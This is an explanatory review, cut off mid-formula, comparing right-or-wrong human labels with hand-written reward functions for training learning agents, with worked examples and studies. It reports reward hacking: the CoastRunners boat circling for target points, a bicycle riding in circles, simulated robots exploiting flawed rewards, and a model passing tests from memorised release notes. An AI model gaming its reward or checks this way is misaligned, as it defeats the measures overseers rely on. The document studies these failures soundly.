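# Right-or-wrong human feedback as a training signal for learning agents, compared with hand-built reward functions

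## Learning agents, reward functions and right-or-wrong labels

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number for what it did, and shifts its behaviour towards whatever earns higher numbers. Usually the numbers come from a reward function, a formula or program that an engineer writes beforehand to score what the learner does. Alternatively, a person can watch the learner act and label each case "right" or "wrong". Researchers have tried both methods in games, on robots and with language models, and have often combined them.

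The *learner* is the system being trained, such as a program in a game, a robot or a language model. The *teacher* is the person or system that judges what the learner does as right or wrong, and each judgment is a *label*.

### A small game with a written score

In *Policy Shaping*, Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues used a simplified version of the arcade game Pac-Man, played on a five-by-five grid with two food pellets and one ghost. The player's figure, Pac-Man, wins by eating both pellets and loses if the ghost catches it. Their reward function gives +500 for winning, −500 for losing, +10 for each pellet and −1 for every time step.

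A *state* is the learner's description of the current situation. Here it consists of Pac-Man's position, the ghost's position and heading, and which pellets remain. There are at most 25 × 25 × 4 × 4 = 10,000 states, and fewer when walls take up some squares. An *action* is one of the four moves (up, down, left or right). A *policy* is the learner's rule for choosing an action in each state, and it may be probabilistic, such as going left half the time.

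The *reward* is the number for a single step. What the learner tries to make large is the *discounted return*, the sum of all rewards from now on, with later ones counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and Griffith and colleagues set it at 0.99. *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (Cederborg, Grover and colleagues, 2015) uses a version of the game with the same scoring, in which the ghost moves at random wherever it has a choice, so two games that start alike can end differently. The learner therefore works with expected returns. The *action value* Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the current policy afterwards. The *state value* V(s) is the average of Q over the actions, each weighted by how often the policy picks it. The *advantage* is A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), which *Recent Advances in Leveraging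 Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) describes as the relative gain from an action over the average action in that state.

In an invented example, Pac-Man is on the bottom row, with the last pellet in the square to his left and the ghost in the square to his right. Moving left wins immediately, for a return of −1 + 10 + 500 = 509. Moving right is fatal, for a return of −1 − 500 = −501. Moving up begins a detour (up, left, down) that reaches the pellet on the third move. If the ghost stays out of the way and the learner finishes the detour, the return is −1 − 0.99 + 0.99² × 509, or about 496.9. If the learner currently goes left 50% of the time, up 40% and right 10%, the state value is then about 403.2.

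| Move | Action value Q | Advantage now | Advantage once the learner always goes left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 509.0 | +105.8 | 0 |
| Up | 496.9 | +93.7 | −12.1 |
| Right | −501.0 | −904.2 | −1,010.0 |

Moving up is better than the learner's current average, although it is not the best move. Once the learner improves, the same move falls below average, even though the board has not changed. The gap also depends on the discount factor. With γ = 0.9, which Cederborg and colleagues used, the detour is worth 410.4, so it loses almost 99 points instead of 12.

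### The same game with two buttons

Cederborg and colleagues recruited 26 volunteers on a university campus. Each volunteer played Pac-Man for five minutes and then watched recordings of games the experimenters had played. After each move, Pac-Man paused briefly, and the volunteer could press "c" for "correct action" or "b" for "bad action". The experimenters used recordings instead of a live learner so that every volunteer would judge exactly the same moves, and any difference in the results would have to come from the experimental conditions. The learner trained afterwards on the stored labels.

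In the experiments of Griffith and colleagues, a person first marked the best move in every state, and a program then labeled the learner's moves "right" or "wrong" by checking them against those marks. Such a program is called a *scripted teacher*. It stood in for a person giving live feedback and let the researchers control how often labels arrived and how often they were mistaken. In both experiments the learner also received the game's own points, so the labels supplemented a hand-built reward function.

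Cederborg and colleagues interpret a press of "b" as a judgement on the choice of action, not on the resulting position or the total points still to come. A volunteer who sees Pac-Man walk into the ghost can therefore press "b" without knowing that the mistake lowers the score by 1,010 points. The detour is harder to label, because a teacher who reserves "correct" for the best move would mark it bad, while one who compares it with the learner's usual play would mark it correct. Griffith and colleagues resolve this by assuming that the teacher has exactly one best action in mind for each state. Other algorithms make different assumptions, so the same button press can change the learner's behaviour in a different way.

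### What a label can attach to, and who gives it

A label can cover more than a single action. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish feedback on a single state or action, a segment of behaviour, a whole episode (one attempt from start to finish) and the learner's behaviour in general. For a language model, the smallest unit might be a word, a segment one step of reasoning, and an episode the complete answer or task.

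Feedback on a whole episode takes less effort to give than feedback on each action, but it is harder to learn from. Suppose Pac-Man dies on its twelfth move. The teacher can label the whole game "wrong" with one press, but that label doesn't show whether the last move was the mistake or whether Pac-Man had walked into a dead end three moves earlier. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. Labelling each move separately would remove most of the doubt, but the teacher would have to make twelve decisions. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that coarse feedback gives the teacher more context, while fine-grained feedback is much easier to learn from but often tedious or impractical to give.

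Some methods compromise between labelling single steps and labelling whole attempts. Guan and colleagues, whose work the survey covers, ask for labels on single steps but present the steps of one episode together, so that the teacher sees them in context. Cui and Niekum have the teacher cut a recording into good and bad stretches, so a few cuts label many individual actions. By contrast, Fu and colleagues and Singh and colleagues use only labels for whether the whole attempt succeeded.

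Even when a label is meant for one action, its timing can make it unclear which one. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi (2020) point out in *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* that a person always reacts after the event, so a label given during live play may refer to an earlier move or to several moves. The pause after each move in the Pac-Man recordings gave the volunteers time to judge that move.

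The teacher who gives the labels may be a volunteer, a paid annotator, a specialist in the task, an ordinary user of the finished product or another AI model. Commercial chat systems collect labels from users through thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Metz and colleagues advise caution in interpreting these labels because pressing a button is optional, so users who do so probably found the answer very good or very bad, whereas annotators have to judge every item. Some researchers have also inferred verdicts from facial expressions or brain signals, though this requires a further model to estimate what the person meant.

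### What a label is not

Several other signals look much like a right-or-wrong label, and the literature does not always keep them apart.

A *numerical rating* is the type of feedback most similar to a right-or-wrong label. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) defines both as functions from a piece of behaviour to a set of permitted values, with {−1, 1} for a label and {1, 2, …, 10} for a rating. Formally, a label is a very coarse rating, but a rating demands more of the teacher, who must apply a whole scale consistently instead of drawing one dividing line. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi report that the numerical rewards people give are usually not optimal. A finer scale also does not necessarily capture finer differences. In the position above, the moves range over 1,010 points, so each step on an even ten-point scale would cover about 112 points, and the winning move and the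 detour would both score 10.

A *comparison* between two attempts also carries about one bit, the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the family of methods behind today's chat systems, most often uses comparisons. The teacher sees two stretches of behaviour or two answers and picks the better one. This can distinguish attempts that would get the same right-or-wrong label. If Pac-Man loses both games, both labels would be "wrong", but the teacher can still pick the better game. If it wins one game in eight moves and the other in fourteen, both labels may well be "right", and only the comparison records that one game was quicker. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that an absolute judgement depends on a standard in the teacher's mind, while in a comparison each attempt is judged against the other. The two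 attempts have to be comparable, though, which is awkward when they began from different positions.

A *correction* specifies the better action. *Newtonian Action Advice* (2018), a paper on teaching by spoken instruction, distinguishes such advice from critique, its word for right-or-wrong feedback. Suppose that exactly one of the four moves is best and that the learner has no idea which. A truthful correction identifies the best move, which gives the learner two bits of information. A truthful "wrong" rules out one move and leaves three, which gives about 0.4 bits. A "right" would also give two bits, but a learner choosing at random gets one only a quarter of the time, so the average label carries about 0.8 bits. However, a correction is harder for the teacher to give. As Metz and colleagues observe, the person has to imagine an alternative to what happened, while a label only requires recognising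 that something went well or badly.

Finally, a *programmed check* is a hand-built reward function that returns only pass or fail, such as a unit test for a piece of software or a comparison with a known answer. Its output looks exactly like a label, but a person giving a label looks at the case first, whereas a programmer writing a check has to define success in code beforehand. The check then applies that rule to cases the programmer never saw. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi include a similar device among the forms of critique. It is a hand-engineered function that marks actions as positive or negative to spare people the work. They add that such functions are hard to build and require programming skill. A scripted teacher is also a program, but unlike a programmed check, it is meant to imitate a person in an experiment.

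### The claims at issue

Right-or-wrong labels may be easier to give than reward functions. Zhang and colleagues offer the analogy of a sports coach who cannot perform at the athlete's level but still gives useful comments. Metz and colleagues go further, claiming that in many real problems a valid reward function is as hard to define as the problem is to solve. The Pac-Man board does not support this claim, since four numbers were enough to specify the game, and Arzate Cruz and Igarashi call defining a reward function trivial when it is enough to award 1 for winning and 0 otherwise. Labels also have a drawback, however. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, judging cases one at a time, with nothing to compare them to, puts a heavy burden on people to stay consistent.

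The second claim concerns *demonstrations*, which are recorded performances of a task for the learner to imitate. A learner that imitates a flawed performance also copies its flaws. But a teacher who could not have played better may still be able to point out which moves were bad. Zhang and colleagues suggest that adding right-or-wrong labels to a demonstration may help the learner outperform the person who gave it.

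The third claim is that errors in the labels limit what an agent can learn from them. The standard measure is *consistency* (C), the probability that a label agrees with the truth about the action. C is 1 for a flawless teacher and 0.5 for a coin toss. Cederborg and colleagues assumed C = 0.7 for their volunteers, an error rate of 30%. The harm depends on how the errors arise. If each label flips independently at random, repetition helps, and at C = 0.7 the majority of three labels on the same move is correct 78% of the time. Cederborg and colleagues build this independence into their algorithm, but they concede in a footnote that it is an approximation, because a person who misjudges a move once may well misjudge it again. A teacher who wrongly believes that a corridor is a dead end will press "bad" there every time, so the majority of three such labels is no more accurate than one.

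## What it takes to write a reward function by hand

The Pac-Man reward function needed only four numbers because the game's rules already define winning and losing. Most tasks outside games have no such rules, so the designer has to decide which events count, how heavily to weigh each one, and how much to reward progress before the learner reaches the goal.

### Events and weights

A reward function for a self-driving car requires many of these decisions. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) lists eight things that could matter about a drive: progress towards the destination, time, collisions, obeying the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience and the effects on the world outside the car. Anything the designer leaves out has no effect on the reward, so a function that scores progress but omits comfort gives the learner no reason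 to avoid violent acceleration. If two items overlap, such as penalties for collisions and for repair costs, the same damage counts twice. The list also depends on whose interests the designer considers, since passengers, manufacturers, regulators and nearby residents want different things.

The weights in a reward function determine how much risk is acceptable. Suppose a completed trip of 10 kilometres scores 1, a car that stays parked scores 0, and a trip that ends in a crash halfway scores −100. Driving breaks even with staying parked at one crash per 100 completed trips, or one every 1,005 kilometres. A designer who writes −100 has chosen that crash rate, though few people would name it if asked what rate is acceptable. To move the break-even point to one crash every million kilometres, the designer would need a penalty of about 100,000.

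Knox and colleagues applied the same calculation to published research. They reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving and studied ten in detail, mostly by corresponding with the authors. For nine of the ten, they could compare a car that stays parked with one that crashes halfway to its destination, and seven of those nine reward functions gave the crash the higher score. None of the nine required safer driving than the researchers' rough estimate for a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17. Under the strictest, a policy could crash 2,000 times as often as that driver and still count as acceptable.

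One of the nine came from work on a racing video game, where real-world safety standards don't apply. There is also a practical argument for leniency, since a heavy penalty can teach an unskilled agent never to move. Knox and colleagues reply that an engineer can start with a low penalty and raise it to its true value as the driving improves.

### Sparse and dense rewards

A *sparse* reward depends only on the outcome, for example 1 for success and 0 for everything else. It is easy to write, and *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) notes that a reward that exactly matches the designer's aim is often sparse. But learning from it can be very slow. Suppose a task takes ten correct moves in a row, with four options each time, and any wrong move ends the attempt. A learner choosing at random succeeds about once in a million attempts (4¹⁰ = 1,048,576).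 Until its first success, every attempt scores 0, whether it made nine correct moves or none.

A *dense* reward function gives some reward at most steps, so the learner has guidance from the start. The author has to put a value on each intermediate step, and any misjudgement becomes part of what the learner maximises. *Reward shaping* means adding such rewards to guide a learner towards the real objective. The 10 points for a pellet in the Pac-Man game work similarly, but do little harm because Pac-Man can eat each pellet only once.

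### A bonus that pays for walking in circles

In a hypothetical task, a robot starts on an open grid, four squares west of its goal. The robot loses 1 point for each move and earns 100 for reaching the goal, which ends the attempt. The discount factor is 0.99. The robot rarely finds the goal by chance, so the engineer adds 5 points for every move that brings it closer, measuring distance in moves. A move away from the goal loses only the usual 1 point.

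The robot can now circle a block of four squares. Moving east takes it from distance 4 to distance 3, north takes it back to 4, west to 5, and south to 4 again. Two of the four moves earn the bonus, so each lap yields 2 × 5 − 4 = 6 points before discounting and leaves the robot where it began. Circling forever has a discounted return of about 150, while walking straight to the goal has a return of only 112.8, because the rewards stop when the robot arrives.

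In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated bicycle for driving towards a goal but did not punish it for driving away. The bicycle rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

The engineer can repair the bonus by charging for each retreat what the function pays for each approach. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, turned this idea into a general rule. The author gives every state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, and adds the following to the reward for moving from s to the next state s′:

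F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

For the robot, let the potential be −5 times the distance to the goal. It is −20 at the start and 0 at the goal. Without discounting (γ = 1), the extra rewards for one lap are +5, −5, −5 and +5, which cancel out. With discounting, the extra rewards along any route add up to

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + …

The potential of each state along the way is added once and subtracted once, multiplied by the same power of γ each time, so it cancels. This leaves −Φ(s₀) and a final term that is zero at the goal and shrinks towards zero on an endless walk. Every route from the starting square therefore gains the same 20 points, whether or not it reaches the goal.

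| Reward function | Straight to the goal | Circling for ever |
|---|---|---|
| Step cost and goal only | 93.1 | −100.0 |
| With 5 points for each approach | 112.8 | 150.0 |
| With the potential-based reward | 113.1 | −80.0 |

Going straight to the goal is 193.1 points better than circling, both with the original reward and with the potential added.

The potential also cancels when comparing actions in the same state. Adding it changes the value of action a in state s to Q(s, a) − Φ(s), which shifts every action's value by the same amount and leaves their ranking and advantages unchanged. Klassen (2016), in a course presentation of the 1999 paper, points out that this holds for every policy, not just the best one, so a nearly optimal policy remains nearly optimal. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse: unless the reward's author knows more about the task, any other kind of addition,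 apart from rescaling the original reward, can make an inferior policy optimal.

Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* shows that a learner that receives the shaping rewards makes the same updates as one that gets no shaping but starts with action values based on the potential. The potential therefore acts as an initial guess about which states are promising, and experience can correct it. The ideal potential would be the value of each state under the best policy, but anyone who knew those values would already have solved the task, so in practice a rough estimate has to do. In one of the 1999 experiments, a move on a grid succeeded 80% of the time and otherwise went in a random direction, so the researchers used the negative of the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. They reported that such potentials can shorten learning substantially.

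### The boat race

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, 2016) describes the best-known case of circling for points, which involved an agent trained on the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. Most people would take the aim to be finishing the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. But the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none directly for moving round the course. The researchers assumed the score would reflect the aim of finishing.

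The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way on the track, but still scored 20% higher on average than human players.

DeepMind (2020) classes the points for targets in CoastRunners as a shaping reward that is not potential-based, which explains why the boat gains by circling. With potential-based shaping, a boat that returns to the same state has no net gain before discounting, whereas in CoastRunners it keeps the points from every lap. Making the shaping potential-based would not have been enough to fix the game, because that only preserves the best policy for the original reward, and nobody had written a reward for finishing the race. Clark and Amodei suggest that a very small amount of human feedback on the agent's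 behaviour might have prevented the circling, but they did not test this.

Research on driving has mostly ignored the rule that shaping should leave the best policy unchanged. Knox and colleagues judged that 13 of the 19 papers they reviewed used shaping, for instance to keep the car near the centre of its lane or to discourage lane changes. A penalty for changing lanes also discourages the car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. Knox and colleagues studied eight of the 13 papers in detail, and none of the eight separated the shaping from the true reward or discussed whether it changed the best policy.

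### Reward design by trial and error

Engineers usually write a reward function, train a learner on it, watch what happens and adjust the numbers. Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 practitioners, and 92% had designed their latest reward function this way. To test this method, the researchers gave 30 people an hour each to train an agent on a small task. The participants came from four American research universities and included 17 doctoral students and seven advanced undergraduates. All of these "experts" had studied or used reinforcement learning, but they did not necessarily have industry experience.

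The task, called Hungry Thirsty, takes place on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it is at the food and not thirsty, and it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step. The aim is to avoid hunger for as many of the 200 steps as possible. Each participant chose a learning algorithm and its settings, and set four rewards, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. A sparse reward of 1 for every step without hunger and 0 otherwise would have been correct, and all the available algorithms could learn from it, but 97% of the participants added shaping.

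When the food and water were in adjacent corners, 83% of the submitted reward functions led to the right behaviour if optimised perfectly. When they were in opposite corners, only 47% did. The other 53% specified a different task from the one people intended, even though they had only four numbers to choose.

One participant reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best and that quenching thirst mattered more than quenching hunger. The rewards were 1.0 for neither, 0.3 for hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for thirsty but not hungry, and −1.0 for both. The learner adds up rewards over time, so although this ranking sounds reasonable, the best policy is to stay at the water, drinking and getting 0.3 for most steps, and never go to eat. In their comments, 83% of the participants ranked situations this way, while only 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate. They were judging how good each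 moment was, much as a teacher does when labelling it, but the algorithm used their judgements as rewards to be added up.

Trial and error also produced rewards that suited one algorithm and failed with others. Booth and colleagues looked at the 22 participants who had tried several reward functions and submitted one that was valid at least in the easier layouts. Fifteen of them (68%) had abandoned a reward function that did much better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. One participant discarded a function that scored 138,092 on the true measure with a common algorithm and submitted one that scored 1,031.

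A larger computer experiment supports this. The researchers tested 5,196 reward functions for this task with discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8. The functions' rankings under the two settings were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of 0.07, where 1 means identical order. All of this evidence comes from a single small task, and most engineers would spend more than an hour. But few real tasks have only four numbers to set and an exact measure of success.

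There is evidence that people without expertise in AI can do better than these results suggest. In *Goals vs. Rewards*, Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025) asked such people to specify what a system should do, either by describing the desired end state or by assigning rewards. Participants were about as successful with rewards as with goals, although they strongly preferred goals. The study used intuitive tasks and simple interfaces, and it did not include right-or-wrong labels, so it cannot settle whether labels are easier. It does suggest that the tools people are given account for part of the difficulty of writing rewards.

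### What a written reward offers

One advantage of a written reward function over a person pressing buttons is that anyone who can read the code can inspect it. Knox and colleagues added up the rewards for two imagined drives to find the functions that favour a crash, and did not need to train a car.

Once written, a reward function also takes almost no human effort to use. For each setting of the discount factor, Booth and colleagues trained ten agents on each of the 5,196 functions, for 2,000 episodes of 200 steps. That required about 20.8 billion rewards per setting, far more than people could have supplied by hand.

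A hand-built reward function applies the same rule every time, whereas a human teacher's attention may lapse or standards may change during the day. Even a sparse reward can therefore help catch a human teacher's mistakes, as the section on patterned errors explains. But a faulty rule is wrong in the same way every time, and a learner that comes across the fault can exploit it until training ends. An engineer who finds the fault can correct it in one place and train again.

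### Rewards written by language models

Language models now write some reward functions, following the same steps as engineers' own trial and error. In Eureka (Ma et al., 2023), a language model reads about the task and the simulated environment and writes several candidate reward functions in code. The system trains a policy on each candidate and keeps the function whose policy scores best. It then gives the model statistics on how the values of that function's parts changed during training, and the model writes a revised version.

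*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a comparison of such systems by researchers at the University of Edinburgh and Anthropic, describes one round of Eureka on a task where a robot arm has to press a button. The model wrote eight reward functions, and the policies trained on them had success rates ranging from 0% to 89%. According to the paper, rewards produced this way typically far surpass those written by people.

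Later systems differ mainly in how they judge and select candidate reward functions. REvolve (2025) uses people's preferences between the resulting behaviours, RF-Agent (2025) explores a branching tree of candidates, and RDA (2026) uses a model that can interpret images to rate whether the robot has completed the task. When the Edinburgh and Anthropic researchers compared six published systems with equal training budgets, REvolve did best on three of the four sets of tasks and RDA did best on the fourth. The other systems performed similarly. The researchers also tested 30 design choices separately, and only four clearly helped.

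In Eureka, a language model writes the dense reward, but a person still has to define the score used to pick the best policy. The same paper shows that a poor definition can give high scores to unnatural movement. Simulated environments often come with a reward function, which researchers use to grade trained policies. On walking and crawling tasks for a simulated humanoid robot, nine of 67 learned policies earned more than 75% of the available reward, but two authors watched the recordings and judged all nine unnatural.

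Only two people rated the learned policies, and both had helped to write the paper. But the researchers also programmed two simple behaviours by hand, hopping while facing backwards and rocking in place, and these earned comparable rewards. The environments' reward functions were therefore flawed, whatever the raters thought of the learned policies. In another task, a robot learned to scratch a patient's itch and scored well, although at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

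### Programmed checks and their errors

In mathematics and programming, developers can often train a language model with a programmed check, such as an answer key or a set of unit tests, instead of using weights and shaping. This reward is sparse, so it works best when the model already solves some of the problems. The check also seems to leave little room for error, because an answer is either right or wrong.

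Two audits that OpenAI published in 2026 show how often such checks can fail. Both covered benchmarks (sets of problems for measuring a model's ability) rather than training data, but the checks are the same kind of unit tests, and the problems came from real changes to existing software. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because OpenAI's o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in the tests or problem descriptions for 59.4% of the 138. Because of how the problems were chosen, that rate does not apply to the whole benchmark, but about 16% of the full set would be faulty even if every other problem were sound.

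The most common fault, in 35.5% of the audited problems, was a test that accepted only one way of writing the solution. One test tried to load a function named get_annotation, which the problem description never mentioned, so a correct solution that used another name would fail. In a further 18.8%, the tests checked for features that were not in the description. In one case, they covered three separate software faults, but the model had received a description of only one.

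A pass on a faulty test can also be misleading, because it can reflect what the model remembers as well as how well it programs. OpenAI found that its GPT-5.2 model had solved 31 problems that the auditors considered almost impossible as written. One problem's test required an option that the description did not specify, and the model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the option from the software's release notes.

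OpenAI at first recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and then audited it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that AI agents under human supervision found 200 of the benchmark's 731 problems to be broken (27.4%), while a separate review by engineers found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% were broken and withdrew its recommendation. Some tests were too strict, as before, but others were too lenient. The engineers judged that the tests for 9.4% of the problems checked too little of what the description asked for, so an incomplete solution could pass. The AI agents found this fault in 4.1%.

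A test that is too strict withholds the reward from correct work, and one that is too lenient rewards the learner for stopping early. If the rates of both errors are known, a training method can partly correct for them, as the section on random errors explains. But many of these errors are specific to particular problems. A correct solution that doesn't use the name get_annotation will fail that test every time the learner submits it. Expert review does not reliably catch such faults, since three experts had independently approved every problem in SWE-bench Verified before its release.

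## Why a verdict is easier to give than a reward function

Anyone who writes a reward function has to decide what to reward, how much to reward it and how the rewards will add up over time. Someone who labels behaviour as right or wrong has to recognise good behaviour, but doesn't have to define it, place it on a scale or add up its consequences. How much effort this saves depends on the task and on how many labels the learner needs.

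### Recognising what is hard to define

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that has to clean a table or scramble an egg. The reward function would have to work from the robot's sensor readings, and it isn't clear how to write one. Demonstrations help only if a person can perform the task or steer the robot through it, which is difficult when the robot has many joints and a body unlike a human's.

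Researchers wanted Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, to do backflips. They watched pairs of clips of its movements, each clip one or two seconds long, and chose the better clip in each pair. After 900 choices, which took less than an hour, Hopper could do one backflip after another and land upright each time.

In *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, White, Wu and colleagues (2024) tried the same thing with right-or-wrong labels instead of comparisons. Six people who didn't know the simulator watched sample videos of good and bad behaviour, then labelled short clips for 30 minutes. The best of the resulting learners could do a backflip. White and colleagues judged the backflips by eye and released videos of only the best, so the experiment shows that labels can be enough but not how reliably they work.

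People can also recognise a correct result when nobody anticipated its form. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RLBFF*, point out that a programmed check may reject "180 minutes" because the answer key has "3 hours". A person sees at once that these are the same length of time.

However, teachers can judge only what they can see. The standard reward functions for the simulated robots penalise large torques, the twisting forces at the joints. Torques don't show up in a video, so Christiano and colleagues removed those penalties from the tasks. A viewer might also miss the itch-scratching robot's 3,000 newtons of force, which a sensor would register.

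### Doing without a scale

A teacher who gives a right-or-wrong label doesn't have to choose a number. To see what difference this makes, Yu, Aronson and colleagues (2023) recruited 90 crowdworkers to watch a robot arm reach for a button and press it, a study they report in *From “Thumbs Up” to “10 out of 10”*. Half of the workers judged each three-second clip "good" or "bad", and the other half scored it from 0 to 10. The workers weren't told that the second 100 of the 200 clips repeated the first 100.

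Sessions averaged 29 minutes and 22 seconds with labels and 29 minutes and 56 seconds with scores, so choosing a number took almost no extra time.

The scores were no less stable than the labels if scores up to two points apart count as agreement. People gave a repeated clip the same label 76.3% of the time and a score within two points of their first 77.7% of the time, though they gave exactly the same score only 25.2% of the time. The two-point allowance makes it easier to agree by chance, but two random scores from 0 to 10 would still agree only 40% of the time, compared with 50% for two random choices between the two labels.

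Scores did vary more from person to person than labels. On average, a person's pattern of scores differed significantly from those of 84% of the others in the group, compared with 58% for labels. This variation matters when researchers pool many people's judgements. Wang and colleagues give it as a reason to avoid five-point scales, because annotators have different ideas of what separates a 3 from a 4.

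Yu and colleagues then trained a separate policy on each person's feedback, using an algorithm called TAMER that treats the feedback as the reward. They ran every policy ten times on the real robot and measured its performance with a hand-built reward function, whose totals could range from −50 to 14. Policies trained on the raw scores did about 0.9 points worse than those trained on labels. The researchers also wrote a filter, STEADY, that sorts each person's scores into a favourable and an unfavourable group. It places a new score in whichever group keeps the two further apart, then weights it by how clearly it belongs there. Policies trained on the filtered scores did 4.22 points better than those trained on labels.

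When the researchers instead converted every score above 5 to "good" and the rest to "bad", the whole gain disappeared. The gain therefore seems to come from how strongly people approved or disapproved, which a good-or-bad label doesn't record. The filter's designers ran this test themselves, on one simple task.

White and colleagues also found that two classes can be too few. One of the researchers rated clips of Cheetah, a simulated running robot, on scales with two to eight classes. Three to seven classes worked better than two or eight, but each scale had only three training runs. In their experiments with scripted teachers, more classes improved results for a simulated walker but worsened them for a simulated four-legged robot. They suspect that the results worsened because the boundaries between the scripted teacher's classes were evenly spaced.

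When people can choose their own rating scale, they may choose a fairly fine one. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026), eight participants decided how many classes to use for rating robot movements. They used between four and twelve, although some classes ended up with only one clip. Doing without a scale therefore saves little effort, and its main benefit is that different people's judgements are easier to combine.

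### Leaving out the sum

A larger advantage of a verdict is that the person giving it doesn't have to add up future consequences. Suppose a robot has to bring a glass of water to a table. It spills the water, then fetches a cloth, wipes the floor, puts the cloth away and refills the glass, which leaves everything as it would have been without the spill. If the teacher gives +1 for each good action and −1 for each bad one, the spill loses 1 point and the four good actions after it earn 4, so a learner that adds up the numbers gains 3 points by spilling the water.

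To prevent this, the teacher has to subtract at least 4 points when the spill happens, before anyone knows how long the cleaning will take. With a discount factor of 0.9, the four later points are worth 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + 0.656, which lowers the minimum penalty to about 3.1. A mess that takes seven steps to clean up needs a different penalty.

According to Cederborg and colleagues, if only the final state matters, the rewards along every path to it must add up to the same total, and a teacher would have to keep track of an enormous amount of information to ensure this. The potential-based bonus in the previous section meets this condition automatically, but its author first has to assign a potential to every state. Without such help, even people who know reinforcement learning can overlook how rewards add up, as the Hungry Thirsty experiment showed.

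A teacher who judges only the choice of action can mark the spill "wrong" and the next four actions "right" without having to add anything up. Cederborg and colleagues also consider dancing, where the steps matter and the final state is always the same. They argue that feedback on dancing should, almost by definition, refer to the action. This advantage depends on the algorithm, because one that adds up the labels as rewards will still favour the spill.

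Labelling an action can still take foresight. A chess teacher who marks a sacrifice "right" has to see roughly where it leads, but only has to decide whether the move is good, not how many points it is worth or how those points will combine with later ones.

### How demanding the feedback is

*Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans* (Koppol, Admoni and Simmons, 2021) compared four ways of teaching in a study of 144 people. Half worked with a simulated lunar lander and half with image captions. Each person gave a thumbs up or down to a single attempt, performed the task themselves, chose the better of two attempts, and marked the best part of an attempt. While teaching, they also had to press a key whenever a circle on the screen turned pink, because people react more slowly when their main task takes more attention. They also rated their own mental effort.

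Giving a thumbs up or down and performing the task were the least demanding, and marking the best part of an attempt was the most demanding. It is therefore easy to label a whole attempt but harder to pick out the part that deserves the label. Performing the task may have been undemanding because the tasks here were simple, requiring only four keys for the lander or a one-word caption for an image.

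Demonstrations can be much harder work with a real robot. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) compared people who chose between options with people who moved a robot's arm by hand to show it what to do. Both groups completed the NASA-TLX, a standard workload questionnaire usually scored from 0 to 100. Physical demand averaged 3.8 for choosing and 31.7 for moving the arm. The groups had only 12 people each and came from separate studies, so they may have differed in other ways.

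White and colleagues compared labels with choices between two clips. Twenty people used each method for 30 minutes, averaging 14 labels per minute with one and 8.7 choices per minute with the other. For Cheetah, a choice took more than twice as long as a label, mainly because the two clips often looked very similar. Participants also found choosing more demanding and discouraging, although they liked the two methods equally overall.

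Short answers can take more work overall if people have to give many of them. In *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026), people judged an assistive robot either by comparing every pair of settings or by commenting in their own words. The comments averaged 73 words, but people rated commenting as less burdensome than the comparisons on every part of the NASA-TLX.

None of these studies asked anyone to write a reward function, so the evidence that labels take less effort is indirect.

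### One bit at a time

The main objection to labels is that each one carries little information. A label carries at most one bit, while a choice among five classes can carry 2.3 bits and a score from 0 to 10 can carry 3.5. Labels often carry less than one bit. If nine out of ten attempts by a beginner are wrong, the average label carries 0.47 bits. Kharyal and colleagues raise the same objection to paired comparisons, and warn that people may have to spend more time on comparisons than on ratings.

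A person who had to supply every reward might have to give a very large number of labels. Each training run in the large experiment by Booth and colleagues used 400,000 rewards, and a person giving 14 labels per minute would need about 475 hours to supply them.

Christiano and colleagues offered an early solution, using paired comparisons. They trained a second program, a *reward model*, to predict the teacher's judgements and supply the rewards. Three processes run at the same time:

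- The learner acts, and a standard algorithm changes its policy to increase the predicted reward.
- The system sends pairs of short clips to the teacher, who chooses the better clip in each pair.
- The reward model adjusts its predictions to fit all the choices so far.

The reward model predicts a reward for each step. Let R₁ and R₂ be its totals for the two clips. The predicted probability that the teacher prefers the first clip is

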